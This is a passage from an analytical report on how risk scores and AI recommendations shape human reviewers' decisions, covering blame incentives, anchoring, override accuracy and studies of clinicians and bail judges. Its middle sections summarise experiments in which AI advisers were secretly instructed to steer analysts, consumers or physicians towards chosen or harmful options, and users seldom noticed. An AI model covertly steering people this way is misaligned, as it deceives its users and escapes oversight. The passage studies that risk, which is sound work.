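The incentive can be written down. As before, let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame the physician expects for accepting a wrong recommendation, and *R* the blame she expects for rejecting a right one. Her expected blame is *pA* if she accepts and (1 − *p*)*R* if she rejects. If she cares only about blame, she rejects the recommendation when

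*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If the two kinds of error bring equal blame, a physician who considers only blame rejects any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong rejection brings twice as much blame as a wrong acceptance, she rejects a recommendation only when she is more than 67 percent sure it is wrong. In the earlier example, she wanted to withhold follow-up from 20 marked patients. She was 60 percent sure that the mark was wrong for ten of them and 90 percent sure for the other ten. She now accepts the first ten marks even though she thinks each is probably wrong. If a wrong rejection brings ten times the blame, the threshold is 91 percent and she accepts all 20. A physician who also weighs her patients' interests would reject more of the marks, but the unequal blame would still make her more likely to accept them.

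The mock-jury results suggest that this pressure is fairly mild. If the liability figures for the brain bleed stand in for the two amounts of blame, *R* is 72.9, *A* is 50.0, and the threshold is 59 percent. With the false-alarm rate disclosed, the threshold is 49 percent. These estimates are rough because both liability figures concern missed abnormalities. A physician who accepts a false alarm usually does less harm than one who misses a bleed, and would probably attract less blame. That lower blame would raise the threshold for dismissing a flag. It would also make overriding in the cautious direction fairly safe for the physician, for example by offering follow-up to a patient the software did not mark.

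Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. The Polish software recorded every changed profile, while an accepted one required no explanation and did not stand out among thousands of others. If a supervisor examines every override but only one acceptance in ten, and judges mistakes as harshly as the mock jurors did, *A* falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold rises from 59 to 94 percent. An office can therefore get staff to accept almost every recommendation without punishing anyone severely, by checking overrides much more often than acceptances.

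Some items on the EDPS's checklist would reduce this pressure. The checklist suggests that organisations state in the reviewer's task description that they can override the system, set a maximum workload for each shift, and make the override controls easy to reach. Operators should be able to halt a system without risking reprisals if they suspect a wider fault, and after a failure, organisations should look for the causes rather than someone to blame.

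The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions. An employer's promise not to punish an override cannot bind a court, but an employer can choose which decisions its supervisors examine. The checklist recommends recording and analysing all overrides, and doing only that could recreate the Polish problem. It also recommends auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10 percent. In the example above, the supervisor already checks 10 percent of acceptances, and the threshold is still 94 percent. She would have to examine accepted and rejected recommendations at the same rate to bring it back to 59 percent.

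## How do scores and recommendations sway a person who formally decides?

A physician who fears blame may accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong. A score can also change her mind, so that she accepts it willingly. The influence may come from the number itself, the label beside it, the order of the list, or an argument supplied with the recommendation.

### Four descriptions of the same patients

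Of the 100 marked patients at the invented hospital, 30 will return within 30 days and 70 will not. The average return rate across all 1,000 patients is 10 percent. The hospital's screen could show any of at least four accurate descriptions of a marked patient.

| Words on the screen | What a reader notices | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| "30%" | A number to compare with other patients' numbers | That it describes a group of similar patients |
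| "3 in 10" | Three people who come back | The seven who do not |
| "Three times the average" | How far this patient stands out | That the average is only 10 percent |
| "High risk" | That somebody expects action | That most patients with this label stay well |

"High risk" conveys the figures least accurately. A physician who takes it to mean "will probably come back" is wrong about 70 of every 100 patients. "Three times the average" could equally describe a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent, which few physicians would act on. The screen could also show "70 in 100 will not return", which refers to the same group but would probably lead to fewer home visits.

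The wording of a risk estimate has changed experts' decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41 percent refused when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, but only 21 percent refused when they read that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. One likely reason is that "20 of every 100" brings actual violent people to mind. Switching a readmission screen from "30%" to "3 in 10" might have a smaller effect, because a return to hospital is much less frightening to picture than an assault.

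Labels also discard information. On Duke's scale, patients who score 21 and 80 get the same colour, but a patient who scores 20 gets a different one. A physician who sees only the colour may also assume that the cut-off is purely medical, when it partly reflects staffing.

An exact number, by contrast, can look more certain than it is. If the invented hospital had based its 30 percent on 100 earlier patients, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 21 and 39 percent, and printing "30.4%" would hide that range. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) worries that a probability or score can make an uncertain future appear more settled than it is. Ji's argument is philosophical and concerns choices such as a career, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale in a discharge decision.

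Designers sometimes try to correct this by showing how confident the system is in each case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration...*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested such a display. Participants who saw the system's confidence followed its recommendations more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. They suggest that knowing when to trust the system is not enough if people have too little knowledge that the system lacks. A confidence display might therefore help a nurse who knows that a patient lives alone more than a physician who has read only the record that the software used.

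### The pull of a number

Even a meaningless number can move an estimate. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. The medians differed by 20 points, about 36 percent of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.

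Expertise does not reliably prevent anchoring. The science writer Requarth recounts a study in which estate agents anchored on a house's listing price about as much as students did, but largely denied it. It was reasonable for the agents to consider the listing price, since it carries some information, but they misjudged how much it had affected them. Requarth argues that any profession claiming to be an exception should bear the burden of proof.

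A risk score usually carries far more information than a wheel, so a reviewer often ought to move towards it. Psychologists measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk at 20 percent, sees a score of 60 and settles on 50. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between her estimate and the score, so she gave the score a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

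Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the nurse is compared with the score. Suppose her estimates typically miss by 20 points and the score by 10, neither runs consistently high or low, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on the score is then 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8, so she moved slightly too little. If she typically misses by 10 points and the score by 20, the best weight is 0.2 and she moved much too far. The measure records only influence, so judging whether that influence helped requires separate evidence about accuracy.

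People also respond to where they think advice comes from. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice and varied its label. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when they believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people.

Weight of advice is hard to measure on a real ward because it requires an estimate made before seeing the advice. If a hospital prints the score in the patient list, a physician may see it before she has thought about the patient. The formula can also exaggerate small changes when the first estimate is close to the advice. A nurse who moves from 20 to 22 after advice of 21 gets a weight of 2, although her estimate has barely changed.

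### What reaches the reviewer, and in what order

Software also influences decisions by directing attention. The physician in the earlier example has time to check 30 of the 100 marked patients. She examines the 30 with the highest scores if the software sorts the list by risk, but a mixture if it sorts by name. Her rights are the same either way, but the order affects which patients benefit from her judgement. She may never see the 900 unmarked patients.

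Ji argues that authority often begins even earlier, when an organisation turns need into a predicted cost, merit into a score, or opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Defaults have more influence than rankings because they also determine the outcome of cases that a reviewer never looks at.

Putting cases in a good order can help the person who decides. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own software for sorting emails that employees have reported as possible fraud. Analysts who used the software found up to 6.5 times as many genuine attacks per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77 percent. Both the order of the queue and the software's explanations contributed to their efficiency. Some of the gain in speed would follow from sorting alone, because analysts who see the dangerous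 emails first find more of them per minute even if they judge each email no better. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain this way.

By drawing attention to what it measures, a score can also change what a reviewer is trying to achieve. A judge ruling on bail has to weigh the risk that a defendant will flee or reoffend against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. A risk score estimates only the risk. In theory it should only make the judge's estimate of that risk more accurate, but it may also lead the judge to give risk more weight.

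In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to decide either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. In the bail task, seeing a risk assessment made participants respond more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan task, seeing one made participants more averse to risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent. These shifts worked against the benefits of more accurate predictions.

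The participants were not judges or loan officers, who might have firmer views about how to balance competing considerations. Still, the experiment separates a score's effect on people's predictions from its effect on how they balance those considerations, and the two are easy to confuse. An agency could introduce a score to improve its staff's predictions and end up with a stricter policy that no legislator or manager had chosen.

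Something similar could happen with follow-up care, where the hospital presumably wants to help the patients who would benefit most. Suppose one man has a 40 percent risk of returning to the hospital because of advanced disease, and a home visit would lower it only to 38 percent. A woman has a 15 percent risk because she is confused about her pills, and a visit would lower it to 5 percent. The visit would reduce her risk by five times as many percentage points, but a list sorted by risk puts him first. A physician who works down that list may gradually come to see the task as finding the patients most likely to return, rather than those a visit would help most.

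### How much of the decision is left to the person?

Douer and Meyer proposed a way to put a number on the person's remaining contribution. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, call it responsibility, but they mean a person's causal share in the outcome, which is closer to effective control than to having to answer for the result. For a system that sorts cases into two groups, they define it as

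*Resp(X)* = *H(X|Y)* / *H(X)*

Here *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the system's classification. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

*H(X)* = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*

For a choice between two actions, entropy is 1 when both are equally common and 0 when the person always does the same thing. *H(X)* measures an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H(X|Y)* measures the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's output. The person's share is 0 if the output removes all the uncertainty and 1 if it removes none.

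The physician at the invented hospital gets very different values depending on how she uses the marks.

| What the physician does with the 1,000 patients | Her share |
|---|---|
| Gives follow-up to all 100 marked patients and nobody else | 0 |
| Withholds it from 20 marked patients | 0.18 |
| Withholds it from 20 marked patients and gives it to ten unmarked ones | 0.35 |
| Ignores the marks and tosses a coin for each patient | 1 |

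In the second row, 80 of the 1,000 patients get follow-up, so *H(X)* is about 0.40. The marks determine what she does with the 900 unmarked patients. Only her decisions about the marked patients, a tenth of the total, remain uncertain, so *H(X|Y)* is about 0.07. Her share is 0.07 divided by 0.40, or roughly 0.18. It nearly doubles when she can also give ten places to unmarked patients, which suggests how much the right to add someone matters.

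The last row of the table shows the measure's main weakness. A coin toss gets the highest possible score because it doesn't depend on the software, although it would be a terrible way to allocate care. The first row shows a related problem, because a physician who examines all 1,000 patients and independently reaches the same answer as the software gets 0, the same score as one who never opened a chart. The measure captures only what the person adds to the system's output, regardless of how hard or how well she thinks.

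Douer and Meyer calculated the share that an ideally rational person would take on, based on how well the person and the system could each tell the two kinds of case apart. They then ran two laboratory experiments in which people sorted cases with the help of systems of different quality. The theoretical shares correlated strongly with both the shares implied by participants' actual choices and participants' ratings of their own contribution. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on the system too little, and so took on a larger share than was optimal.

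When a system is far more capable than the reviewer, even an ideally rational reviewer will contribute little, whatever formal role the organisation has assigned. Aghion and Tirole's model led to a similar result because checking takes effort. But even if checking takes no effort, a much less capable reviewer gains little by departing from the system's recommendations.

### An agent that takes sides

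A recommendation can also come with an argument, which gives the reviewer both an answer and a way to defend it. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 27 October 2026, tests this directly. It starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

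In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to advise an imaginary client, a farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing caused another. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent but had not defined productivity.

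They had to make four analytical choices along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels of output and adjust for other differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership;
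- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair. For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

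On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favored 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers had registered four effects they planned to estimate. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent's leaning had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's leaning | p-value |
|---|---|---|
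| Which option analysts chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86 percent express the same result. If no analyst chose an option merely to defy the agent, its leaning determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, analysts would have chosen the same option whichever way it leaned, and the coin matched their choice half the time, or in 14 cases. Adding those 14 to the 72 gives 86.

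Douer and Meyer's formula makes the same behaviour look much more independent. If both options were equally popular overall, 86 percent agreement would leave the analysts a share of about 0.58. Entropy falls slowly as agreement rises, because an observer who predicts correctly 86 percent of the time is still quite unsure about any one choice. An organisation that reported only this number could give a rather flattering picture of its reviewers.

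The fourth row shows that when an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time. This result is the hardest to explain away because these analysts already had an opinion. In other cases, many analysts probably had no opinion before the agent raised the choice, so they had little to lose by following a reasonable suggestion.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, and the data do not rule out that it was zero. But each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent. An analyst could therefore draw her own conclusion from results that the agent had largely shaped. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used the randomly assigned leanings on the analytical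 choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. Their predictions were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer.

This may be the trial's most useful result for someone who wants to know who controls a decision. An organisation that safeguards only the final sign-off by a person can miss influence over the earlier steps that made one answer look right.

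The analysts' accounts gave little sign that the agent had influenced them. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Wright (2026) notes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned at random.

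The evidence does not prove unconscious manipulation, although some coverage treated it as proof. People who find an argument persuasive usually repeat it without naming who made it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a supervisor who read the written reasons would have had little chance of detecting the agent's part in them. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

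### How far the trial can be trusted

The hidden instructions probably made the agent more influential than an ordinary one. It argued for a single option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The analysts did not often make up for this one-sided advice. In 39 percent of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick.

An agent without such instructions also favored certain options, choosing the same five in 91 percent of the researchers' runs. But the trial did not measure how closely analysts would follow an agent that had a steady preference and did not press it on them.

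The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, so a late registration offers less protection. The 72-point gap would appear under almost any reasonable analysis, but the late registration is a reason for more caution about the weaker effects.

The trial also used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Wright suggests that seasoned farmers or board members might have resisted more. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence within the trial. But with only 50 analysts, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

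The agent's influence did not obviously make the work worse. Both options in each pair were defensible, and the agent also wrote code and caught mistakes. IT之家 reports that 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

That comparison is much weaker than the coin flips, because 新智元 reports that the group without the agent consisted of 11 people who had chosen not to use AI. Such people may differ from the others in skill, habits or patience. The percentages correspond to about 6 flawed analyses out of 11 without the agent and 3 out of 50 with it. That gap is still large enough to suggest that the agent helped, and an employer might gladly let an agent tilt the choice between two reasonable methods in return for fewer coding errors.

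In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used one AI agent for the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less of it. The study was small and did not randomly assign how much each person delegated, so it cannot show that delegation caused the invalid work.

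Relying on the same model also creates a risk that no single analysis would reveal. If ten teams use the same model and all prefer yield per hectare, their agreement looks like ten independent judgements but may reflect a single bias in the model. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that the same bias could shape many results at once. The invented hospital would face this problem if it sent disputed cases to a second physician who used the same software, because the software might sway both physicians in the same way.

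### Advisers with hidden aims

The agent in Anthropic's trial was told to be honest, but an experiment that Sabour, Liu and colleagues published in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026 used advisers whose hidden aim was to steer people towards a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one best option and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an AI adviser.

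One adviser was neutral. Another had a secret scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the user settled on a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options and nothing for the best one. A third had the same rule and a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with the secret rule multiplied the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. If one person in ten would have preferred an inferior option anyway, odds five times as high would bring the share to about 36 percent, rather than 50 percent. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones.

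Most people still found the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial problems, 86.8 and 78.9 percent called the two misaligned advisers helpful, against 97.5 percent for the neutral one. In the emotional problems, 86.5 percent called one misaligned adviser helpful, against 87.2 percent for the neutral one. A hospital that judged its software by staff satisfaction could easily miss a misaligned goal, for example if the vendor earned a fee for every home visit the software recommended.

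The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect, so an adviser with the wrong goal may not need special skill in manipulation. Some participants reported, unprompted, that they had noticed possible ulterior motives. The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles, which a typical decision support system would not have.

Physicians fared no better in their own field. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno, Corriero and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians from 42 countries work through anonymised cases from neurocritical care, which treats patients with life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. Each physician used the same AI model under two conditions. The model was secretly instructed to steer them towards the correct decision in one condition and towards a harmful one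 in the other. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which decisions were correct and which were harmful.

At the decision points the researchers targeted, the physicians made harmful decisions 2 percent of the time with the benign version and 49 percent with the hostile one. Correct decisions fell from 83 to 25 percent. Experience gave no clear protection, and most of those who made a harmful decision reported nothing unusual about the hostile version. These physicians had the expertise and authority to reject the advice, so an organisation cannot rely on those alone to protect patients from a hostile system. The experiment does not show how often hospitals use such a system, and most faulty advice comes from error rather than hostile instructions.

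Advice that people find convincing does not always change what they do. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision with incentives attached after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots also shared more facts and gave more reasons. Even so, donations did not differ between the three groups.

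An average could hide some influence if the chatbots persuaded some people to give more and others to give less. Another possible explanation is that people already know how they feel about giving money away, whereas many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial had probably never formed a view on how to measure a farm's productivity before the agent offered one.

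## When people override a recommendation, are they right?

A reviewer who resists the pull of a recommendation may be correcting a mistake or making one. For yes-or-no decisions, the net effect depends on the override rate, *r*, and the override precision, *p*. Every override of a wrong recommendation adds a right decision, and every override of a right one removes a right decision. Accuracy therefore changes by

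*rp* − *r*(1 − *p*) = *r*(2*p* − 1)

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 850 of them right, and reviewers override 100. If 40% of the overrides are correct (a precision of 0.4), reviewers fix 40 mistakes and make 60 new ones, which leaves 830 right decisions. A precision of 0.6 leaves 870, and a precision of 0.5 leaves the total unchanged at 850.

Reviewers can be careful and still have a precision of 0.4. Only 150 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, so people who overrode 100 at random would be right about 15 times and finish with about 780 right decisions. Reviewers with a precision of 0.4 find mistakes at nearly three times that rate, but their overrides still produce slightly worse decisions than accepting every recommendation would.

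### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed patient and an unnecessary phone call. At the invented hospital, the software is right about 860 of the 1,000 patients (the 30 marked patients who return and the 830 unmarked patients who don't). A physician who cancelled every follow-up would be right about 900, which would raise accuracy by four percentage points without helping any patients.

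To correct for this, let *m* be the cost of giving no follow-up to a patient who will return, and *w* the cost of giving it to one who won't. When the physician withholds follow-up from a marked patient, she saves *w* if she is right and loses *m* if she is wrong. The override pays on average when *pw* > (1 − *p*)*m*, or

*p* > *m* / (*m* + *w*)

When she gives follow-up to an unmarked patient, the costs switch places and the break-even point is *w* / (*m* + *w*). The formula has the same form as the one for blame, but these costs fall on patients and the hospital instead of the reviewer.

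If a missed return is four times as bad as a wasted follow-up, she needs a precision above 80 percent when she withholds follow-up, but only above 20 percent when she adds it. With a wasted follow-up counted as one unit of harm, her overrides on the 20 marked patients in the earlier example do more harm than good, because at 75 percent precision she saves 15 units and loses 20. Suppose she also gives follow-up to ten unmarked patients, three of whom would have returned. Her precision on those is only 30 percent, but she gains 12 units and loses 7. A hospital that pooled all 30 overrides would report a precision of 60 percent and miss that she did harm by withholding follow-up but helped by adding it.

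### Wrong advice in the laboratory

The precision of overrides depends first on whether people notice wrong advice, which researchers can test by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

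| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to correct a wrong suggestion, but even they missed more than half. All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth or more of the right suggestions. If these rates held across the 40 later images, an inexperienced reader would have corrected between two and three wrong suggestions and rejected between five and six right ones. A very experienced reader would have corrected about five wrong suggestions and rejected about five right ones, with little net effect on accuracy.

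Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been hard to grade anyway, so the gap between the columns could overstate the harm the suggestions did.

Two other studies of medical images make that explanation less likely to account for the whole gap. One, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers check 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI system raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced ones stayed at 19. Each group probably had just three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the effect.

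The second study suggests how a cancer missed by the AI comes to be missed by the reader too. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI system wrongly cleared the image. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which left them little basis for overriding the AI.

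Training in AI and the freedom to ignore its recommendations might help people judge when to override them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had both, in the summer of 2025. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the recommendations.

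Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The flawed-advice group received erroneous advice in only half of its cases, so the loss on those cases may have been nearer 28 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1 percent in the flawed-advice group.

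The trial had no group without AI, so it measures how much bad advice hurts compared with good advice, but not whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. Still, physicians who had just spent 20 hours learning to be sceptical followed enough bad advice to lower their scores, even though nobody had told them to use it.

### A system that slowly fails

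A fault can also make a reliable system gradually worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 48 participants, whom they count as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. They had read that the system was 96 percent accurate in validation, but the researchers set its advice to be right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

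Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of them had to answer before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, participants caught some of the AI system's errors and adopted others, and they did better than the system but worse than participants did unaided.

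Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100 percent there by always choosing the opposite.

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes reviewers think before they see or accept advice, for example by making them answer first. Answering first did not help in the study by Schlicker and colleagues. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time after seeing the advice, which is close to chance, while those who saw the advice first were right 65 percent of the time. Those who answered first also grew less confident in their initial answers, although these were as accurate as before. The researchers tentatively suggest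 that participants doubted themselves instead of a system advertised as 96 percent accurate. The study had 24 people in each group and a fixed order of blocks, so it gives a reason not to rely on cognitive forcing alone but does not show that it backfires in general.

The first and last blocks also show that override precision depends as much on the system as on the person. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every override was right and precision was 100 percent. For the same participants in the first block, only one recommendation in ten was wrong, and overall accuracy was 81 percent. Even if they caught all ten errors in every 100 cases, they must also have rejected about 19 correct recommendations, so their precision was at most 35 percent.

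### Experts who reject right advice

Cardiologists in another experiment lost accuracy by trusting a system too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system they had developed to recognise a dangerous narrowing of the heart's main outlet valve. A panel of experts judged that 100 of the 200 ultrasound examinations used in the study showed severe narrowing. The system flagged all 100. Five other cardiologists, reading without the system, recognised 79 percent of them.

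When the cardiologists could see the system's answer, they recognised 84 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. They rejected about 16 of every 100 correct flags. Most of the errors were in patients whose blood pressure difference across the valve was lower than doctors expect in severe disease. The cardiologists probably found this measurement reassuring and trusted it over the software.

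The cardiologists had some reason for caution, because the system also flagged 18 of 50 patients with only moderate narrowing. These patients had other signs of heart damage, so flagging them might still have been useful. But a cardiologist who had never used the system could not easily tell a useful warning from an exaggerated one. The advice cut the average reading time from about 6 minutes to 4.5, so a hospital might call the software a success regardless of its effect on accuracy.

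### Judges who override bail recommendations

In laboratory studies, researchers know the correct answers, so they can check whether an override was right. In court, they can observe how released defendants behave, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Judges' overrides are also hard to evaluate because some reflect values. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more willing to accept risk.

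Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided both problems by comparing each judge in a large mid-Atlantic US city with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they compared her results with those expected from releasing the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. Leniency alone therefore cannot make a judge do worse than the algorithm. She does worse only if the people she releases miss court dates or face new arrests more often than those the algorithm would have released in their place.

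To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges therefore release people much like those whom strict judges detain, and what those people do after release indicates how the detained defendants would have behaved. The method has to extrapolate to defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained, but several ways of doing so gave similar results.

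Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the usual rate. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm did so in both accuracy and fairness.

The good and bad judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. They overrode recommendations equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in background was that the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

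The skilled and less skilled judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay.

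Public pressure made judges override less without making them more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant shortly before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. This is consistent with the earlier argument about blame.

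A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame for being lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. A low override rate in such cases may therefore mean that the recommendations allowed judges to do what they already preferred.

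### A court experiment in Wisconsin

The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to judicial discretion. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

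| Recommendation | Did the judge see it? | Cases | Judge decided the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | No | 344 | 195 (57%) |
| Cash bail | Yes | 335 | 162 (48%) |
| Release on a signature | No | 599 | 89 (15%) |
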